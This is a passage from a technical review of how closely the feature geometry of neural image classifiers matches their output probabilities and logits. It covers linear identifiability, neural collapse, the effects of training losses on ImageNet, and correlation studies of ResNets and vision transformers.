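The construction preserves some of the feature geometry even when the correlation is near zero. In the four-class example, each cluster rotates as a rigid body, so distances between images of the same class do not change. If the clusters are tight, most images keep their nearest neighbours. The networks differ in how the classes are arranged. A nearest-neighbour comparison could therefore give the two networks a near-perfect similarity score while canonical correlation gives them a low one.

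### Why the probabilities of unlikely classes matter

The proof of linear identifiability recovers the features from log-ratios between classes. With two features, locating an image in feature space requires the log-probabilities of three classes. When one class has nearly all the probability, KL divergence gives almost no weight to the other two, so it loses the information needed to locate the image.

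Nielsen and colleagues designed the log-likelihood variance distance to keep that information. For each class k, let s_k be the standard deviation across images of log(p_k / p_0). The central term of the distance is the standard deviation, across images, of

log p_k / s_k − log p′_k / s′_k

where the primes refer to the second network. It makes the same comparison for the log-probability of the reference class and takes the largest value over classes. A similar term exchanges the roles of images and classes. Two further terms compare the scales themselves and have a very small weight in the experiments. They are there to ensure that the distance is zero only for equal distributions.

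Lengthening all the weight vectors multiplies the log-ratios and their standard deviations by the same factor, which cancels when the log-ratios are divided by their standard deviations. This is why the distance stays near 1.32 in the table.

The accompanying theorem limits the dissimilarity of the features to at most 2Dε when the distance is at most ε, where D is again the number of features. The dissimilarity measure expresses each network's features as log-ratios, standardises them and finds matching directions with high covariance. It compares the class weight vectors in a similar way and uses the worse of the two results. It ranges from 0 for a complete match to 1 for no linear relation, so the theorem is informative only when ε is below 1/(2D), which is 0.25 for two features and 0.01 for fifty. The theorem also requires a slightly stronger version of the diversity condition.

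A simpler distance works too. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use the average squared Euclidean distance between two networks' centred logits, d². They prove that the mean canonical correlation between the features is at least

1 − d² / (Dμ)

where μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the D directions in which they vary. With 50 features, a μ of 0.1 and a d² of 1, the correlation is at least 0.8. If μ is 0.01 instead, the bound is −1 and guarantees nothing. Directions along which the logits hardly vary are therefore a weak point of this guarantee.

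Closeness in logits implies closeness in probabilities, because the average KL divergence is at most half of d². The reverse holds only if no class probability ever falls below some floor τ. In that case

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL

With 100 classes, τ cannot exceed 0.01, so the multiplier is at least about 8,500. If τ is one in a million, the multiplier is about 760 million. For a confident classifier, the KL divergence would have to be extremely small for this inequality to usefully constrain the logits or features. Switching to the symmetric Jensen-Shannon divergence would not solve this problem, because the dependence on τ is already close to the best possible for that measure.

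It is unclear whether the unlikely classes deserve this much weight. Their logits may encode how a cat image relates to lorries and ships, or they may be mostly noise that training did not need to correct. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained to match another model's logits can learn that model's noise as well as its structure.

### What trained networks show

The proofs show that models can have similar probabilities and dissimilar features, but training might not produce such models. Nielsen and colleagues looked for them among networks trained on CIFAR-10. To satisfy the diversity condition, they gave a ResNet-18 two penultimate features instead of the usual 512, and trained it several times. A second, small network produced the class weight vectors.

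Each class formed a cluster in the plane. Some classes, such as truck and automobile, were neighbours in every run, but other neighbours varied between runs. The truck cluster lay between automobile and ship in one network, and between automobile and horse in another. These two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their features was only 0.55.

The pair resembles the construction in its rearranged clusters, but the two networks do not have similar probabilities. The KL divergence between them is 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other, higher than in the first row of the simulated table. For scale, the divergence of a fully confident prediction from a uniform guess over ten classes is 2.30. Two networks can reach the same average loss if each does well on images where the other does badly, so similar losses do not imply similar distributions.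 Nielsen and colleagues nevertheless describe the distributions as close in their discussion. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that two networks with almost equal loss can arrange their classes differently.

Their theorem does not explain the pair either, because the log-likelihood variance distance of about 1.55 gives an upper limit of 6.2 on the dissimilarity, which can never exceed 1 anyway. The two-feature design also limits what the result implies for ordinary classifiers. When ten clusters are spread around a plane, each has few immediate neighbours, so some similar classes must end up apart. A 512-dimensional space has room for many more neighbours.

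Networks with more capacity appear to learn more similar features. In a synthetic task, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to classify points in a plane by their angle, with layer widths from 16 to 256 and twenty random starts per setting, and kept only those with more than 90 percent accuracy. As width increased, the log-likelihood variance distance between networks fell, their features became more similar, and both measures varied less between runs. Smaller distances went with more similar features even where the theorem's bound was too loose to guarantee this.

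In the 2026 paper, Nielsen and colleagues tested the choice of output distance more directly, through distillation. They trained some student networks to minimise the KL divergence from a teacher's probabilities, and others to minimise the absolute or squared differences from its logits. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the teachers and students were ResNets of different sizes with 50 features each.

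| CIFAR-100 network | Accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 54.0% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.515 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 49.2% | 0.767 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 49.3% | 0.763 |

The students have nearly the same accuracy, but those trained on logits have features much closer to the teacher's. A second image experiment, on synthetic pictures of birds, shows how this difference could affect interpretation. The teacher had learned both the bird's class and an attribute such as the colour of its crest, and a linear classifier could read the attribute from the teacher's ten features with 92 percent accuracy. Accuracy was 72 to 75 percent for the students trained on logits but 6 percent for those trained on KL divergence, close to the 3 percent or so expected from guessing.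 All the students classified the birds with 92 or 93 percent accuracy.

In the bird experiment, the students trained on logits also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how well each training method worked rather than what each distance measures in principle. The CIFAR-100 comparison does not have this problem, but its classifiers are weak and have far fewer features than a standard ResNet.

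Other researchers have observed linear similarity between networks trained in the usual way, although the results above might lead us to expect little, since KL divergence is closely related to the ordinary training loss. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something besides the loss, perhaps the early phase of training, may account for this similarity.

### Linear networks and the effect of noise

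Braun and colleagues analyse simpler networks, for which they can describe every solution completely. These networks have two layers of weights with no nonlinearity between them, so the features are h = W₁x and the output is ŷ = W₂W₁x. Training minimises the squared error without a softmax, so the outputs are closest to logits. Two networks have the same function only if their actual readouts produce the same outputs. The feature comparison is stricter than a canonical correlation because it uses the inner products between the features of different inputs, which change if one direction is stretched.

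Besides the exchange between features and readout, such networks can have features that carry task-irrelevant aspects of the input, provided that the readout cancels them. As a result, networks with the lowest possible training error can have almost any feature similarity matrix. For a task of placing items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found a solution with correct outputs whose features, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. A network can also keep its features and change its function if its readout changes.

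Braun and colleagues then asked what might favour features that reflect the task. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to input noise favours them, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. The expected extra error from input noise is proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖².

Noise in the weights has a different effect. When the noise in each layer is suitably scaled, the expected error is a constant plus a multiple of

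‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains the training inputs. Large features amplify errors in the readout weights, and large readout weights amplify errors in the features. With a single input of 1 and a single feature, weights of 2 and 2 give an output of 4, and so do weights of 8 and 0.5. The sum of squares is 8 for the first pair and 64.25 for the second, so the balanced pair is much more robust.

In the general case, the training data fully determine the feature similarity matrix of the networks most robust to weight noise, so the features of two such networks can differ only by a rotation or reflection. The formulas for these networks also imply that feature geometry and output geometry agree within each network. The matrix of inner products between features is the square root of the corresponding matrix for the outputs, so both have the same principal patterns, although the strong patterns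 dominate more in the outputs. Choosing the network with the smallest weights also gives a unique feature similarity matrix, but usually a different one. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different feature similarity matrices if one has the smallest weights and the other is the most robust to weight noise.

For nonlinear networks, the evidence is experimental. Braun and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They reshaped its features for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set, though the probabilities did change. In a stricter test, they made changes that keep every output exactly the same, such as adding units that the readout ignores, duplicating units or rescaling them. These changes also altered the feature similarity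 matrix. The altered networks lost accuracy faster when noise was added to the weights, though the loss was smaller with duplicated units because their errors partly averaged out. These results from a small network match the linear theory, but there is no corresponding proof for a deep classifier with a softmax.

### Whether similar features imply similar functions

Braun and colleagues find that two models can have similar features but different outputs, and the reverse. Almudévar and Ortega conclude that representational similarity implies functional similarity, but not the reverse. The two conclusions are compatible because Braun and colleagues compare actual outputs, while Almudévar and Ortega compare what ideal readouts could extract from the features.

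Almudévar and Ortega call two sets of features representationally similar if each contains all the information about the image that the other does. This definition doesn't involve distances or angles. Any reversible transformation of the features, however much it distorts them, preserves the information, so the transformed features count as similar to the originals. Functional similarity is the same condition applied to the label instead of the image. Since the label is a function of the image, features with the same information about the image must have the same information about the label. But features can have the same information about the label without having the same information about the image. For example, one network may retain the background colour and another the camera angle, although both retain everything relevant to the label.

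A second version of the theorem restricts the transformations, for example to linear ones, and uses a procedure called stitching. Researchers fit a map from the first network's features to the second's, then apply the second network's readout unchanged. For penultimate features, a linear map followed by a linear readout is another linear readout, so stitching also amounts to refitting the readout.

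| Result | Features count as the same if | Functions count as the same if | Same features, same function? | Same function, same features? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear identifiability | An invertible linear map relates them | All softmax probabilities are equal | Not without matching readouts | Yes, given diversity |
| Braun and colleagues | Inner products between inputs are equal | The actual outputs are equal | No | No, except among the networks most robust to weight noise |
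| Almudévar and Ortega | They contain the same information about the image | Ideal readouts could use the same information about the label | Yes | No |

The disagreement about the fourth column comes from the readout. If two networks have identical inner products between features, a rotation or reflection maps the first network's features onto the second's. Some readout of the first network's features would then reproduce the second network's outputs exactly, even if the first network's own readout does not.

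The definitions of feature similarity also differ. If the elephant-shaped features are a reversible transformation of the original ones, they contain the same information, so Almudévar and Ortega would call the two sets similar. Braun and colleagues compare inner products, and by that measure the two sets are dissimilar. This stricter definition is the relevant one for interpreting a network through nearest neighbours or a similarity map, because a reversible transformation can change every neighbour.

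Almudévar and Ortega tested their claims on 58 vision models and 12,459 pairs of layers, comparing only layers from the same type of architecture. They measured functional similarity as the stitched network's accuracy divided by the original network's accuracy, and representational similarity as the share of variance in one layer's features that a fitted map could predict from the other's. For both measures, they took the lower score of the two directions. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability of a functional score above 0.95 approached 1. Many pairs had high functional scores despite low representational similarity, as the theory allows.

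Two networks can have a perfect stitching score and still disagree substantially in their outputs. Almudévar and Ortega argue that if stitching causes no loss of performance in either direction, the two sets of features contain the same information about the label. Their proof treats equal loss as equal information, but features that give equal loss can contain different information. Suppose each of two networks reduces an image to one feature, "cat" or "dog", and each is wrong about a different tenth of the cats and a different tenth of the dogs. Passing either network's feature to the other's readout leaves the loss unchanged, so stitching works perfectly. But the networks give different labels to a fifth of the images, and their two features together identify more labels than either does alone. The result that representational similarity implies functional similarity does not depend on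 treating equal loss as equal information.

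## Training experiments that bring the two geometries together or apart

The theorems show which features are compatible with given outputs, but not which of them training produces. Papyan, Han and Donoho described one common outcome in 2020 and named it neural collapse. As a network approaches it, the features, readout weights and logits all take on the same simple arrangement. Feature geometry and output geometry then agree almost perfectly on the training images, but both contain little information beyond the labels.

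### Neural collapse

Neural collapse develops late in training, after the network has learned to label nearly all its training images correctly. *BCE3S* (2025) and *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) define it by the same four properties:

- The features of every image converge to the average for its class.
- The class averages become equally far from one another and from their common centre. This arrangement is a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four.
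- The readout weights of each class point from the common centre towards that class's average.
- The readout gives each image the label of the nearest class average.

The logits follow from these properties. Let m_k be the average feature vector of class k after we subtract the common centre. With K classes, the simplex means that

m_k·m_k = r² and m_j·m_k = −r²/(K − 1) for j ≠ k

If the weights are w_k = a·m_k, an image of class c has a logit of ar² for its own class and −ar²/(K − 1) for every other class, plus a constant. The constant must be the same for all classes, or the readout would sometimes disagree with the nearest class average. The logit vectors therefore also form a regular simplex after we subtract each image's mean logit.

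With three classes, r = 1 and a = 4, every leopard has centred logits of (4, −2, −2) and probabilities of about 0.995, 0.0025 and 0.0025. Every jaguar has the same numbers with the first two positions swapped. In each of the three spaces, all pairs from the same class have one similarity value and all pairs from different classes have another, so CKA between any two spaces is 1.

This agreement contains no information about which classes resemble each other. The features of a leopard image are as far from those of a jaguar as from those of a lorry, and the classifier gives both wrong classes the same probability. Differences between two leopard images have also disappeared from both geometries. A high agreement score between features and outputs may therefore mean only that both reproduce the labels.

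The features of an image that the network did not see in training may not land on a class average. The collapsed readout scales all K − 1 dimensions spanned by the differences between class averages by the same factor, so feature distances and logit distances within those dimensions are still proportional. Feature differences in all other dimensions do not affect the logits.

The usual measure of the first property has a related blind spot. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* gives it as

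Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / K

where Σ_W describes the variation within classes, Σ_B describes the variation among class averages, and Σ_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B, which inverts it only along directions where the class averages differ. The measure is roughly the ratio of within-class to between-class variance, averaged over those directions. In the miniature cat-and-dog classifier, if cats and dogs had the same average h₂, the measure would ignore all variation in h₂. A value near zero is therefore compatible with large feature differences that never reach the outputs.

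Neural collapse also affects comparisons between models, because the training features of two fully collapsed networks differ only by a shift, rotation, reflection or rescaling. CKA between them is therefore 1. The rearranged clusters that Nielsen and colleagues constructed can't occur in fully collapsed networks, because a reflection undoes any swap of two corners of a regular simplex.

Exact collapse makes the K class means equally spaced, which requires at least K − 1 features. ViT-B/16 has too few features for its 1,000 classes, so it cannot collapse exactly. The diversity condition for linear identifiability requires more classes than features, so it and exact collapse can both hold only when there is exactly one more class than features.

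### When the best solution is a simplex, and when training misses it

E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Emergence of Simplex Symmetry in the Final and Penultimate Layers*, derived the arrangement for an idealised network that can give any image any logits. Their argument starts from the convexity of the softmax loss, which means that replacing all the logit vectors in a class with their average never increases the loss. The loss stays the same only if the vectors differ only by a constant added to every logit, which the softmax ignores.

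The loss has no minimum if logits can grow without limit, since enlarging the logits of a correct classifier always reduces it. E and Wojtowytsch therefore limit the length of the logit vector to R. The best vector for an image then has

- √((K − 1)/K) × R for the correct class
- −R / √(K(K − 1)) for each wrong class

With three classes and R = 4.9, this makes the leopard's logits (4, −2, −2). They proved a similar result for the features, assuming that feature length is limited and that the readout cannot lengthen any vector.

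These results describe the best possible solution, which training may not find. E and Wojtowytsch give two counterexamples for networks with a single hidden layer. In the first, a straight boundary can separate the classes. Under certain conditions, gradient descent approaches the classifier with the widest margin, which can be a linear function of the input. Its logits then vary from image to image within a class. In the second, three inputs lie on a line, with the outer two in one class and the middle one in another. Because the first layer is linear, the network's outputs for the three inputs cannot vary independently.

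In both cases the network could represent functions that are constant on each class and have arbitrarily low loss, but gradient descent generally does not converge to such a function. Because the last layers of a deep network form a shallow network, E and Wojtowytsch conclude that we should not expect uniform logits within a class unless earlier layers have already arranged the images conveniently.

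Suppose a linear classifier has logits (sx, −sx), and two cat images have x = 1 and x = 3. Training lowers the loss by increasing s.

| s | Logits of the two cats | Logit distance | Probabilities of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) and (3, −3) | 2.8 | 0.881 and 0.998 |
| 5 | (5, −5) and (15, −15) | 14.1 | 0.99995 and nearly 1 |

The logits of the two cats move apart while their probabilities converge. The spread of the logits stays constant relative to the distance between cats and dogs, so the probabilities can collapse without the logits collapsing.

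### More spread in the logits than in the probabilities

Deep networks show a similar difference. In *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) wanted to search an image collection with an updated network without reprocessing the whole collection. They searched with normalised logits or softmax probabilities, because each coordinate of these outputs corresponds to the same class across networks.

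In a simplified case, training adjusts each image's logits directly, starting from zero. Each gradient step adds a multiple of the one-hot label (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others) minus the current probabilities. The first step raises the correct logit and lowers all the wrong ones equally. The wrong classes remain tied, so every later step goes in the same direction, towards one corner of a simplex. In a real network, images share weights, so these exact ties need not hold.

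Ricci and colleagues then tracked measures of neural collapse late in the training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Relative to the variation between classes, the logits varied more within each class than the network's softmax probabilities did. The logits' class averages were also less evenly spaced and less closely aligned with the ideal directions for neural collapse. ResNet-50 and DenseNet showed the same pattern on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes.

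This comparison is between two output spaces, and its result depends on the softmax temperature. At a very high temperature, probabilities are almost a linear function of the centred logits, so the two would have nearly the same relative spread.

The retained spread appears to help with unfamiliar categories. Ricci and colleagues tested five ImageNet classifiers from a public repository, ranging from AlexNet to a recent transformer hybrid, and three vision transformers. They counted how often the closest match to a query shared its label, and averaged over searches within one network and between networks.

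| Networks | Test images | Softmax probabilities | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five mixed architectures | ImageNet | 74.3% | 60.7% |
| Five mixed architectures | Places365 | 15.9% | 21.4% |
| Three vision transformers | ImageNet | 78.9% | 71.8% |
| Three vision transformers | Places365 | 18.3% | 25.7% |

Places365 contains photographs of scenes, in categories that differ from those the networks learned. Probabilities worked better for finding images of the original classes, and logits worked better for finding scenes. The averages include searches between networks, where poorer alignment puts logits at a disadvantage, so they do not isolate the effect of within-class spread.

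### Nine training losses on ImageNet

The training loss also affects how far features spread within a class. In an earlier controlled comparison, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each of nine losses (*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, 2020).

They measured class separation as

R² = 1 − (average cosine distance within classes) / (average cosine distance over all pairs)

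R² is 1 when all the images in each class have features pointing in the same direction. The transfer results come from freezing the features and training a new linear classifier on other datasets, such as Stanford Cars, which has 196 types of car. The fifth column of the table gives the standard deviation of the cosines between class averages, which would be 0 under neural collapse.

| Loss | Main feature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation R² | Variation in cosines between class averages | Accuracy on Stanford Cars |
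|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | The ordinary loss | 77.0% | 0.349 | 0.119 | 60.3% |
| Label smoothing | Gives every wrong class a small target probability | 77.6% | 0.420 | 0.096 | 54.8% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | Treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question | 77.9% | 0.427 | 0.080 | 56.1% |
| Dropout | Sets random features to zero during training | 77.5% | 0.461 | 0.085 | 54.7% |
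| Logit normalisation | Fixes the length of the logit vector | 77.8% | 0.517 | 0.060 | 45.4% |
| Extra weight penalty | Penalises large readout weights more heavily | 77.7% | 0.572 | 0.086 | 50.3% |
| Logit penalty | Penalises large logits | 77.7% | 0.601 | 0.057 | 48.3% |
| Cosine softmax | Uses cosines between features and weights as logits | 77.9% | 0.641 | 0.045 | 36.7% |
| Squared error | Fits the logits to fixed target values | 77.2% | 0.845 | 0.011 | 15.3% |

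The accuracies span only 0.9 percentage points, while R² ranges from 0.35 to 0.85. Networks with greater class separation tend to have more evenly spaced class averages, so their features contain less information about which classes are alike.

R² alone does not measure that spacing. It can also differ from CKA between the features and the one-hot labels, although Kornblith and colleagues describe the two as equivalent for balanced classes. If all leopards and all jaguars had the same feature vector, and all lorries had another at right angles to it, R² would be 1. CKA with the labels would be only 0.71, because only the labels separate leopards from jaguars.

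The ordinary softmax networks were far from neural collapse. Averaged over the directions in which class averages differ, the variance within classes was about 21 times the variance between them. Kornblith and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on held-out images was highest. At that point the networks labelled 93.6 percent of the training images correctly, so they had not reached the stage at which collapse normally appears. Longer training would not necessarily have brought them closer to collapse, because their class separation peaked at the 32nd pass through the data and then fell.

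More recent papers give a mixed picture. *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2026), a paper on radar images, cites an argument by Tom and colleagues that practical networks rarely collapse perfectly without extra regularisation (added constraints on training). Ricci and colleagues cite work from 2022 and 2025 in which collapse became stronger as networks grew wider and deeper. Neither statement is a new measurement of a large ImageNet classifier.

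### What label smoothing changes

Label smoothing penalises the differences among wrong-class logits that could show a leopard's resemblance to a jaguar. If the classes are leopard, jaguar and lorry, the smoothed target for a leopard image might be (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) instead of (1, 0, 0). Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.933, 0.060 and 0.007, making jaguar nine times as likely as lorry. The ordinary loss is 0.069, the same as if the two wrong classes were tied. The smoothed loss is 0.325, compared with 0.291 for a tie.

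Kornblith and colleagues credit Müller, Kornblith and Hinton with showing in 2019 that label smoothing moves class averages towards a regular simplex and improves calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy). Both effects appeared in the ImageNet comparison, where smoothing reduced the variation in cosines between class averages from 0.119 to 0.096 and the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 7.3 to 1.6 percentage points. It also lowered the ratio of within-class to between-class variance from 21 to 9.

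Those changes are well short of full collapse, and not every property moved towards it. A loss can make features more compact without aligning the readout with them. Kornblith and colleagues measured the mismatch between the readout weights and the centred class averages, which is 0 when the two are proportional and 2 when they are unrelated. The mismatch was 0.92 for the ordinary loss and 0.95 with smoothing, but 0.33 with the extra weight penalty.

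The size of the change also depends on the distance used. Smoothing raised class separation by 0.07 when Kornblith and colleagues measured it with cosine distance, but by only 0.03 with Euclidean distance. This suggests that smoothing made the directions of the features within a class more uniform than their lengths.

### Similar accuracy, different networks

Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to find where the losses had changed the networks. Corresponding layers were very similar across losses for most of the network's depth, and consistent differences appeared only from around the thirteenth of ResNet-50's 16 blocks. In the penultimate layer, 92.8 percent of feature values were non-zero with the ordinary loss, compared with less than 25 percent with logit normalisation, cosine softmax and squared error.

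The outputs changed as well as the features, even though the accuracies were nearly equal. When two networks both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong class more often if they were trained with the same loss function. Even the most similar pair of networks gave different labels to 13.9 percent of the validation images. Calibration also varied, and the gap between confidence and accuracy reached 9.0 points with the logit penalty.

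The experiment shows that a training objective can greatly alter feature geometry with little effect on accuracy. It doesn't show whether feature geometry can change while the outputs stay the same, or which geometry better explains a particular decision, because each loss altered the features, the readout and the predictions together.

A second experiment varied only the temperature, the number by which cosine softmax divides the cosines during training. As Kornblith and colleagues raised it from 0.04 to 0.08, accuracy stayed between 77.5 and 77.6 percent, but class separation (R²) rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy on Stanford Cars fell from 45.1 to 25.7 percent. Accuracy can also rise with almost no change in class separation. Stronger data augmentation, which trains the network on more heavily altered copies of the images, raised the accuracy of ordinary softmax networks from 77.0 to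 77.7 percent, while R² went only from 0.349 to 0.353.

Across the nine losses, greater class separation was associated with lower average transfer accuracy (rank correlation −0.93). Kornblith and colleagues found the same pattern in Inception v3, a different architecture, where the ordinary loss gave the best transfer on seven of eight datasets. When they retrained whole networks on the new tasks instead of freezing the features, average accuracy differed little between losses, ranging from 85.1 to 86.4 percent.

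Features with high class separation worked better for the classes the network was trained on. When Kornblith and colleagues replaced the original readouts with new ones trained on 40,000 additional ImageNet photographs, the ordinary softmax features gave the lowest accuracy, and features with greater class separation did substantially better. This probably explains the one exception among the transfer datasets. Slightly greater separation helped on a collection of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are also ImageNet classes.

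## Measurements inside one classifier

In 2024, Wald and colleagues directly measured how closely features and outputs agree within each of seven ImageNet classifiers, something the comparison of nine training losses could not show. Other researchers have compared classes instead of images, and a group of physicists has compared two geometries at each point of a classifier's internal space.

### Correlating features with probabilities

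Wald and colleagues compared the similarity in the last hidden layer with the JSD of the softmax probabilities for every pair among 2,000 randomly chosen images. They measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which shows how closely two quantities follow a straight line. A value of −1 would mean that JSD falls in an exact straight line as feature similarity rises.

| Classifier | Cosine similarity | Cosine similarity after spatial matching | RBF kernel |
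|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | −0.276 | −0.326 | −0.176 |
| ResNet50 | −0.248 | −0.291 | 0.040 |
| ResNet101 | −0.192 | −0.276 | 0.091 |
| ConvNextV2-Base | −0.134 | −0.098 | 0.117 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.046 | −0.100 | −0.077 |
| ViT-L/32 | −0.138 | −0.188 | −0.134 |
| DinoV2-Giant | −0.012 | −0.044 | −0.008 |

ConvNextV2 is a more recent convolutional network than the ResNets. DinoV2-Giant is a large vision transformer first trained without labels. Even for ResNet18, which has the strongest correlation in the first column, a straight line accounts for only 7.6 percent of the variance in JSD.

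The second column uses spatial matching. An ordinary comparison pairs each of a ResNet's 49 grid positions with the same position in the other image. Spatial matching can pair it with any position in the other image, and chooses the one-to-one pairing with the largest total inner product. Rearranging the positions doesn't change the length of the full vector, so matching can raise the cosine similarity between two images but never lower it. The correlation changes because the similarity rises more for some image pairs than for others.

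The gains were modest. The largest was for ResNet101, from −0.192 to −0.276. ConvNextV2 was an exception: its correlation weakened with cosine similarity but strengthened with inner products, from −0.132 to −0.171. Wald and colleagues had expected matching to matter less on datasets like ImageNet, where the main object is usually near the centre of the picture.

The last column uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which turns Euclidean distance into a similarity between 0 and 1:

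k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel's correlation with JSD was positive for three networks, meaning that images with closer features had slightly more different probabilities on average. Wald and colleagues concluded that the kernel was unsuitable for predicting output similarity.

The width σ may be part of the problem. They set it to the square root of the median distance in each batch, so a pair at the median distance D has a similarity of exp(−D/2). If D were 50, that would be about 10⁻¹¹, and the correlation would depend almost entirely on the few closest pairs. But the width is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A fixed width would not affect a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, and the rank correlation was also positive for these three networks when Wald and colleagues repeated the test with 20,000 images.

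### Why the correlations are hard to interpret

Wald and colleagues suggested that the correlations may be generally low because the features contain information irrelevant to the prediction, or because the similarity measures need improvement. The choice of image pairs is a third possible reason. Only about 0.1 percent of random ImageNet pairs share a class. If a network confidently assigns two images to different classes, their JSD is close to its maximum of 0.693, whether the classes are leopard and jaguar or leopard and lorry. Most JSD values are therefore probably near the maximum.

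A simplified calculation shows how much the share of same-class pairs could affect the correlation. Suppose that pairs from the same class have a JSD of 0 and all other pairs have a JSD of 0.69. Suppose also that feature similarity follows a bell curve in each group, with equal spread, and that the same-class average is five standard deviations higher. A randomly chosen same-class pair would then be more similar than a randomly chosen different-class pair 99.98 percent of the time. Yet the Pearson correlation between feature similarity and JSD would be only −0.16, because so few pairs share a class. If half the pairs shared a class, the same network would have a correlation of −0.93.

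ResNet18's −0.276 is therefore compatible with close agreement on which images belong together, but doesn't establish it, because the real distributions may differ considerably from those in the calculation. The near-zero value for DinoV2-Giant is harder to explain by the choice of pairs alone, since all seven networks received images sampled the same way.

JSD near the maximum also depends on confidence. If a network assigns two images to different classes with 99 percent probability each and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes, the JSD is 0.686. At 90 percent, it is 0.623. This difference adds variation that feature similarity would have to predict, even though it is unrelated to how much the images resemble each other.

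Using 20,000 images instead of 2,000 did not remove these problems. The share of same-class pairs stayed about the same, and so did most of the correlations. ResNet18's went from −0.276 to −0.279 and ViT-B/16's from −0.046 to −0.058. Rank correlations differed from these. With cosine similarity and no matching, ResNet18's rank correlation was −0.231, while the other six networks' were between −0.007 and −0.034. With the RBF kernel and matching, ViT-L/32's reached −0.392. The result for ViT-L/32 can therefore be almost zero or moderately strong for the same images, depending on how we measure feature similarity.

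Separately, Wald and colleagues probably did not compare the penultimate features h. They do not state whether they took the features before or after the network averages over grid positions. But averaging leaves only one vector per image, so the matching step would have had nothing to rearrange, yet matching changed the correlation for every network. They also describe their method as working directly on the representations, in contrast to retrieval methods that use one global vector per image.

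In a ResNet, the readout receives a feature vector averaged over 49 positions. The inner product of two such vectors is the average of all 49 × 49 = 2,401 inner products between a position in one image and a position in the other. The ordinary position-by-position comparison uses only 49 of those products, and spatial matching uses a different 49, so neither measures the similarity of the vectors that the readout receives.

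The mismatch is larger for ViT-B/16. At the usual image size, it has 196 tokens, one per image patch, plus a class token that gathers information for the prediction. The standard readout uses only the class token, so if the comparison covered all the tokens, at most one vector in 197 was an input to the readout.

Erasure forced by the shape of the readout cannot explain the pattern of low values. ResNet18 and ViT-B/16 both have fewer features than ImageNet has classes, so their readouts don't have to discard any feature direction. ResNet50's readout must discard some, yet its correlation is much stronger than ViT-B/16's. However, averaging over positions also erases information, reducing ResNet18's 25,088 numbers to 512. If Wald and colleagues compared the features before this step, about 98 percent of the dimensions in the comparison could not affect the output.

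A better test would compare the vectors that the readout receives. It would report results separately for pairs from the same class, from related classes and from unrelated classes, so that the last group did not dominate the results. It would also compare images predicted with similar confidence, or repeat the test at several softmax temperatures.

The same test should include the centred logits as a benchmark. If their similarity had a correlation of only −0.35 with JSD, most of the shortfall from −1 would come from the softmax, the choice of pairs and the use of a linear correlation. A feature correlation of −0.30 would then be about what we could expect. If the correlation for the logits were −0.90, the same −0.30 would point to a real difference between features and logits. Splitting h into the part that affects the probabilities and the part that doesn't would then show whether output-invisible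 directions caused the difference. The margin of error should come from resampling images rather than pairs, because each image appears in 1,999 pairs.

### Class similarity from the readout weights

At the class level, the readout weights give a table of similarities without any images. Each entry is the cosine between two classes' rows of W, which indicates how similarly the readout weights features for those classes. To see why these cosines might predict the probabilities, suppose an image's features point exactly along the leopard weights, so that h = a·w_leopard. Without biases, the logit of any class j is a·(w_leopard·w_j). If all the weight vectors have length 1, the leopard weights have a cosine of 0.5 with jaguar and 0 with lorry, and a is 6, then the logits for leopard, jaguar and lorry are 6, 3 and 0. Jaguar is then about 20 times as probable as lorry.

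Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks*, used this idea to train a small network from a larger one without the original data. They computed the cosines between the larger network's class weights and used them to generate plausible softmax probabilities for each class. In a prediction generated for leopard, for example, jaguar would tend to get a higher probability than lorry. They then constructed artificial images for which the larger network gave those probabilities, and trained the small network on them.

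| Dataset | Accuracy with artificial images | Accuracy with the original images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.77% | 99.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 79.62% | 89.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.56% | 80.08% |

These scores are only indirect evidence that weight similarity matches output similarity, because Nayak and colleagues did not correlate the weight cosines with the larger network's probabilities on real images. Their artificial images worked better than images constructed to give one class all the probability. But the probabilities were less extreme and also followed the class similarities, so either difference could explain the improvement. Generating probabilities from shuffled similarities would show how much the similarities themselves contributed.

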